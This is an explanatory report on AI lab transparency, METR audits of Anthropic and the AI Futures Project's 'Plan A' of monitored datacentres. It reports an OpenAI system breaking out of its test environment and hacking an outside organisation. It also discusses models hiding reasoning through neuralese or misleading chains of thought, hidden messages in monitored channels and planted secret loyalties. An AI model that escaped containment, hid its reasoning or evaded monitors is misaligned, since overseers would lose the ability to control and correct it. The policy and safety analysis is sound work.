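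Economists have modelled a related problem, and their result gives Kokotajlo some support. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic, describes a model in which two firms compete to improve a dangerous technology. Each advance raises the chance of a disaster that would permanently wipe out both firms' profits. The danger comes from developing the technology rather than using it, and both firms know how it grows. If each firm can monitor the other precisely enough, both eventually stop in every equilibrium (every outcome in which neither gains by changing its own plan). But each would prefer to stop only after confirming that the other has, so one firm has to take the risk of stopping first. The researchers conclude that a stable outcome depends on transparency and on whether each firm can regard the other as trustworthy and rational.

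Under those assumptions, the information that helps a rival catch up also lets both firms stop. But in reality there are more than two AI companies, and they disagree about how large the danger is. A public leaderboard also might not be precise enough, since a company could leave its newest model off it.

One LessWrong commenter valued secrecy because they hoped that in the last week or two the developers would hide their progress from the White House and adjust the AGI to work for humanity, whatever the government had ordered. The commenter gave Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, as an example, and thought such a move might add a few percentage points to the chance of a decent outcome. It would mean trusting a very small group to have good character, which Kokotajlo no longer does.

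### Whether outside access invites misuse

Ten thousand researchers would include some careless people and perhaps a few malicious ones. The sceptic asked whether Kokotajlo would simply accept that risk, and pointed out that companies don't give academics "helpful-only" models, which haven't been trained to refuse dangerous requests. Safety researchers often want these models, but a bad actor could use them without being refused.

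The reply was that companies could screen conversations automatically, and that giving 10,000 people access is a small risk compared with a public release. At that scale, the replier worried mainly about biological weapons and perhaps help to competitors, but doubted that competitors would gain much if each researcher could process only a limited amount of text.

The sceptic accepted most of this. They had originally worried that a company often can't tell from a conversation whether a researcher means harm, since a legitimate test of a dangerous ability looks much like an attempt to use it. But they agreed that monitoring could be very good if each researcher had a small allowance and people read about 0.1% of the transcripts with AI help.

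If those audits sample conversations at random and the auditors recognise misuse when they see it, they have a 95% chance of reading at least one bad conversation from a user who has had 3,000. The chance falls to about 10% for a user with 100 bad conversations and 0.1% for a user with one. Random audits would therefore work well against a competitor distilling the model through thousands of questions, but they would hardly ever catch someone who needed one answer about a pathogen. The automatic screening would have to catch that person.

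### How much companies disclosed in 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly shared part of Kokotajlo's concern. In July 2026, according to the programmer Simon Willison, Amodei was among 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, he called on the industry to slow down. Neither request is a promise to train nothing in secret. Anthropic does warn, in its statement on open-weights models, that the most dangerous model may be one "trained in secret", but it is referring to a model belonging to the Chinese military.

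What readers learn from Anthropic's reports on its own research can depend heavily on which version they see. Its public report of August 2026 described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version that Anthropic had shared with METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. From numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

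The public statement was literally consistent with the estimate, but it was more reassuring than the private text. This also mattered for safety. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A public leaderboard with actual numbers would have let anyone see how close the judgment was.

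METR published its own estimate on 5 November. Most of the staff who worked on it judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", and the LessWrong sceptic had nearly the same worry. METR could still share its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

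This arrangement is much better than silence, because readers at least know that something is missing. But METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to read it. Additional reviewers should help most with ambiguous evidence like this, but outsiders couldn't examine it.

Outside access to internal models has advanced further. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. METR argues that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is much more promising than the usual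 practice of assessing each model at release. Regular assessments also fit Kokotajlo's argument better, because he fears what happens before any release.

In October, Anthropic went further and gave METR staff access similar to its employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose corporate signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. So it shows this material to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. Anthropic wants evaluators who own no shares in the company they assess.

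METR's team at Anthropic has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and the company can still require redactions. Kokotajlo asked for at least 10,000 researchers, but they would only send questions to the models, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Even 10,000 researchers with that access couldn't have discovered that a private report was less reassuring than the public one. Six people, though, can pursue only a few lines of research, and they see only what the company permits. The two kinds of access would work well together.

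Published safety arguments have already drawn the kind of criticism Kokotajlo hoped for. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that respondents to such surveys are often badly calibrated. METR also thought the overall argument overlooked the possibility of a substantial speed-up before full automation.

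Legislators have been more cautious. SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025 after the failure of SB 1047, requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, so officials learn about internal models but the public may not. The law also protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the act, to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It does not protect an employee who merely thinks the company's safety case is weak and says so online.

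## The later plan for almost fully public AI research

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a second scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, which goes much further towards openness than the 2025 essay. It recommends, rather than predicts, "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Thomas Larson led the work on the scenario.

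Kokotajlo gave the plan's four principles in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). They are to buy time by avoiding an intelligence explosion, to make AI research totally transparent, to spread AI across many companies and countries, and to make progress reversible by destroying the newest datacentres if the agreement collapses. He thinks the first two would bring about the third. In August he told Lawfare that transparency was "in some sense, the foundation of the deal".

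The team calls the second principle total research transparency. Nearly all frontier AI research would be public as it happened, while model weights stayed secure.

| | Essay, April 2025 | Plan A, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Best internal test results and safety cases | Nearly all frontier research, including algorithms, code, experiments and training runs |
| Outside access | At least 10,000 researchers can query internal models | Anyone can buy computing time and experiment on half-trained models, as company researchers do |
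| Kept secret | Weights; training methods are not on the list of things to publish | Weights, much of the training data, some training settings, and customers' conversations |
| Who must act | Companies, or one government by regulation or executive order | The United States and China together, then other countries |

In 2025, Kokotajlo defended disclosure partly by arguing that safety cases and test results do little to help anyone race faster. Algorithms clearly do help, but Plan A can still make them public because it assumes that both governments already limit how fast anyone may go. Although helping rivals was the main objection to the 2025 measures, publication under Plan A is meant to help other companies and countries catch up, so that nobody has a monopoly.

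Without an agreement, publishing every algorithm would still have a drawback. Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the order of events, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. The case for publishing every algorithm would be much weaker during that first stage, because there would be no agreement yet.

### How the datacentres would work

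Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027 and contributed some text to the new scenario, describes the agreement in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two governments would start by tracing the world's AI chips and moving them to datacentres that both can inspect. The team estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips.

There would be two kinds of datacentre. Inference datacentres would run finished models for customers, accepting any request but releasing only the output of an approved model. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that limiting the bandwidth between chips would make these sites extremely inefficient for training. Companies would train new models and run experiments in research datacentres. They would still own and operate these sites, but auditors and monitoring devices from both countries would ensure that everything was logged in one of two internal databases.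 A third database would be public.

- The opaque database holds the weights, the numbers a model computes while it runs, some datasets and some training settings. No human can look at it directly, even inside the company.
- The transparent internal database holds everything else, including code, prompts and the AIs' chains of thought (the reasoning they write out as they work). Only researchers on the site can read it directly.
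- The public database records whatever enters or leaves the site.

Anyone could request material from the transparent internal database, or have an AI search it and write a short report. But a research site could send out only about 1 megabyte a second in total, and people would bid for this capacity in a continuous auction. A free public copy of everything sent would go online, so the winning bidder could choose what came out but couldn't keep it private.

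The cap works because algorithms are small and weights are large. A megabyte holds about as much text as a long novel, so the code for a new training method could leave in seconds. A 3-terabyte model is 3 million megabytes, so stealing it would take 3 million seconds, or about 35 days, even if a thief used the whole channel. A thief who hid the weights in ordinary traffic, using 1% of the channel, would need nine and a half years. Alexander writes that stealing weights over the network would take decades, which for a model of this size implies using less than 1%.

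It is unclear how much anyone could hide in the traffic. One reader complained in the LessWrong comments on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* that the plan sets a numerical standard for verifying computing power (99.99% confidence that 99.9% of it has been checked) but none for hidden messages in the monitored channels.

The plan also partly fills a gap in the 2025 proposals, which didn't say who would track what people use the AIs for. AIs that do AI research would have to run inside the research datacentres, where their prompts would go into the transparent database. AIs that build robots or study engineered pandemics would run at inference sites, and guards would carry their logs to the research sites for safety researchers to study. Most other corporate use, including legal work, counts as lower risk. Companies could do it without keeping records as long as the model was behind the frontier,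 so an executive might still be able to use an older model to hunt for a whistleblower without leaving a record.

### The price in leaked algorithms

The team compared total transparency with three alternatives, and estimated how much algorithmic progress would leak under each option that allows new training.

| Option | How it works | Share of algorithms leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research is public | About 67% |
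| Filtered transparency | Researchers work inside a guarded site with auditors from both countries. They can go home, and redacted reports can come out | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors stay inside and can't communicate with anyone outside | About 14% |
| Shutdown | Governments ban large-scale AI research | No estimate, since nobody discovers new algorithms this way |

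The team describes these figures as very rough and invites security experts, "which we are not", to make better ones. Some progress wouldn't spread even if companies published nearly everything, because it consists of huge datasets or depends on particular hardware. Nearly half would leak even from a guarded site, because researchers can memorise an algorithm and take it home. If the estimates are about right, publishing everything instead of filtering it would let another 20 percentage points of progress spread.

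Algorithmic security would save much more, but it would recreate the silo. So little information would come out that outsiders would have to trust the auditors inside. This would still be an improvement on OpenBrain's silo, because the auditors would come from two rival governments.

The team accepts the highest leak rate because it fears bad regulation more than covert projects. Under the agreement, officials would have to decide which abilities are too dangerous, which algorithms to ban and which safety research is worth its side effects. If the evidence were secret, the only experts who had seen it would work for the regulated companies. Officials could show it to rival companies, which would gladly expose a reckless competitor, but those companies would share an interest in avoiding industry-wide rules. Publishing the evidence would let anyone analyse it and let courts use it. People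 could also compare how a regulator treated different companies to see whether it was punishing the ones it disliked.

A covert project would be slow because it would have so little computing power. One of the plan's authors explained on LessWrong that, in the scenario, such a project has the equivalent of about 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a world with 200 million, half of which do AI research. Kokotajlo guessed in the Lawfare interview that a tenth of the computing power makes research about three times slower. At that rate, a project with a two-hundredth of the legal researchers' computing power would be about twelve times slower. Leaked algorithms would speed it up, so the plan tries to limit how many new ones there are to leak by having regulators steer companies towards larger training runs and towards improvements that are hard to copy.

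### Weaker incentives and visible loyalties

Plan A also has two arguments for openness that are not in the 2025 essay.

The first is that companies race to find better algorithms because secret algorithms are their main advantage over competitors. If everyone sees a discovery immediately, it is worth less to the company that made it. The team's example is "neuralese", in which AIs reason in numbers that people can't read, rather than in words. Many researchers would regret losing readable chains of thought, but each company has a reason to work on neuralese in case somebody else gets there first. With total transparency, a company would know if a competitor was seriously trying to develop it, and would gain no lasting advantage by trying too. With filtered transparency, the advantage would stay private, and a company that had developed neuralese might try to persuade officials that it was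 less dangerous than it sounded.

This argument is probably weaker than the team first thought. One LessWrong commenter objected that it neglects the advantage of being first. Another described an exchange on the podcast *Buying Into the Singularity*, where the host, Nevin Freeman, suggested that publication might motivate researchers more than secrecy does. DeepMind and the early OpenAI had to let researchers publish to attract them. Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project found Freeman's point compelling, and agreed that "the load-bearing part of the algorithmic slowdown" has to come from regulation.

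The second argument is that public research would make secret loyalties easier to detect. A company could train a chatbot with 100 million users to subtly favour a political candidate, or a government could order it to. Under Plan A, monitors from both countries would record every step of training and publish the record, so anyone could check whether a company had lied about the values it was putting into its AI. Filtered transparency would rely on auditors, who might be too busy to notice a bias or might have the same bias themselves.

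The team claims that total transparency "basically kills this threat". That seems too strong, because much of the training data would stay out of public view, including some datasets in the database that no human can open, and those would be good places to hide a loyalty. The plan would still make planting one much harder, because outsiders could test the model for it and anyone planting it would have to get it past a rival government's monitors.

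### The case against publishing

The team concedes that companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them. A company that expects to find its model lying may prefer not to look if it can't hide the result. Filtered transparency would be better in this respect, since only auditors and other companies would see the findings. But total transparency would let outsiders buy computing time and run the tests themselves.

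The team also expects opposition from the leading companies, which would lose their advantage, and from much of the US executive branch, which would be giving information to a geopolitical rival. The team puts the chance of the plan or something like it happening at 5–20%, according to the summary Rodriguez and Cox published with the podcast interview. Kokotajlo's own estimate rose from 15% to 18% after an OpenAI system broke out of its test environment in July and hacked an outside organisation.

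The strongest critic in the LessWrong thread wanted almost the opposite rule. They argued that limits on giant datacentres won't help if researchers keep talking freely, because somebody will probably publish an algorithm efficient enough to make a superhuman AI on modest hardware. The critic instead wanted governments to restrict advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearances and make spreading it a serious crime, as the United States does with some military technology. Under this proposal, Chinese and American officials would work in each other's laboratories. The critic saw slower research as the main benefit, since AI has advanced largely because companies gave their ideas away. For example, Google published the transformer, the design OpenAI and Anthropic built their success on.

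Another commenter asked what would happen once both governments knew of such an algorithm, since each could run it in secret. The critic admitted this would still be very bad, and put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95%, but valued any delay before then. One of the plan's authors replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to assess risks and safety cases, but was open to the stricter version if there was enough political will and a way to limit the harm.

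The critic's alternative has no good answer to secret cheating by the two governments. But the objection does identify Plan A's most important assumption, that dangerous AI will continue to need enormous amounts of computing power. Alexander accepts that if people could train it on university-grade hardware, no agreement between countries that distrust each other would work. Publishing research would make such training possible sooner, and governments couldn't take back what had been published. Another commenter pointed out that a published technique might also make existing open-weights models dangerous. The limit on outgoing data wouldn't affect weights that people already have.

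### What outside auditors can't find out

Ajeya Cotra of METR responded to the plan in July. She had just helped run METR's first assessment of the risks from internal models at four companies, and she used it to explain what total transparency would add.

METR had to explain in advance how each piece of information it wanted to publish was closely connected to misalignment. So it first decided what argument it wanted to make about the risk, then wrote questions to fill in the parts. It could ask whether the companies used neuralese, which all four said they didn't, but it couldn't ask them to describe their training in detail, which might have revealed problems nobody had thought to ask about. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors.

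Lawyers and communications staff then reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they had told METR. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss the material. The researcher who tested Anthropic's monitoring from inside hid how the work was going from his manager for three weeks. Once METR could talk to more people, those people raised many new considerations. This is direct evidence for Kokotajlo's claim that a small group misses things, and it comes from someone describing the limits of her own organisation's work.

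Cotra thinks total transparency would also make vague rules enforceable. Many companies say they try not to put too much training pressure on their models' chains of thought, because a model might learn to write reasoning that looks good and hides what it is doing. Nobody can define "too much" precisely, and several companies have trained on chains of thought by accident. If the training were public, researchers at rival companies could object as soon as they saw something worrying.

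But she doesn't expect to get it. It would mean forcing some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States to give up much of its lead over China. She thinks the world will probably have to settle for outside audits, and she wants more assessments in which auditors work inside the companies. The access METR gained at Anthropic in October is a step in that direction, and should let auditors find problems they didn't know to ask about.
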